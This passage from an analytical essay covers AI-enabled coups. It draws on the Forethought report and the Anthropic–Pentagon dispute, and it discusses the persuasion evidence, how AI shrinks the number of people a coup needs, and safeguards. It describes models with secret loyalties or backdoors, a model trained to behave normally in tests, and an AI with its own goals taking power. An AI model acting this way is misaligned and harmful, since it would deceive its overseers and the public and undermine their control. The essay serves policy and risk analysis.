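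Evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments is weak so far. Campaigns tried AI text messages in the 2026 American midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world. Rival campaigns can also buy similar models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then go to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

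### Helping a faction seize the state

A small group might not need public support. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that AI could remove one of the oldest checks on power, the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. In December 2024 the South Korean president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them held back from using force, and parliament voted against the decree within three hours. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI would not face such reluctance.

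A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be refused or exposed by one of them. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers:

- A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to him alone.
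- The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the government or army later relies on.
- A few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson also considers private groups that build their own armed forces. These groups would need factories, and a force large enough to defeat an army would be hard to hide. Military coups and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the limits on their power are more relevant to a narrow lead because they use forces the state already has.

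The three recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The Anthropic dispute shows a problem with relying on companies' rules. A company's ban on mass surveillance might stop a president from abusing AI, but it also gives the company a say over an elected government's decisions. A legislature could settle this by writing the limits into law. If the government runs the model itself, a limit that exists only in a contract will not stop a coup. Developers would have to train the model to refuse to help with one, and people outside the government would have to be able to check that it still refuses.

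The argument about replacing soldiers applies less to the near future, because today's armies are mostly people and building enough robots to replace them would take years. AI could replace planners, analysts and lawyers sooner, so a plot would need fewer people, but it would still need soldiers. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to control it, so an AI with its own goals could take power instead.

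### Whether a government would act in time

The obvious objection is that governments notice threats to their power and respond. The American government banned Anthropic from federal work within three days of giving it an ultimatum, in a dispute over only two restrictions. A company that openly sought power could expect a much harsher response, and the police could arrest its staff and seize its offices and data centres.

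Secrecy might prevent such a response. Even a company that invites outsiders in can keep a great deal hidden, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Secret loyalties would be even harder to find. The Pentagon justified its ban partly by warning that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but that means the same worry applies to every supplier. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, but a model trained to behave normally in tests might pass.

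A government might also depend on a company too heavily to act against it. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude even though it had other suppliers. If one company's AI ran a government's cyber defences and the best alternative was a year behind, switching during a crisis could be dangerous. But such dependence usually builds up over years, so a government can avoid much of it by keeping a second supplier ready.

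Speed could help a company act before courts and legislatures can respond. More than a year after the Pentagon first demanded new terms, judges were still deciding whether its ban was legal. AI could improve a great deal in that time. But a president can act within days, so speed helps a president at least as much as a company. A private AI lead therefore seems more likely to help people who already hold high office expand their power than to let a company take power from them.
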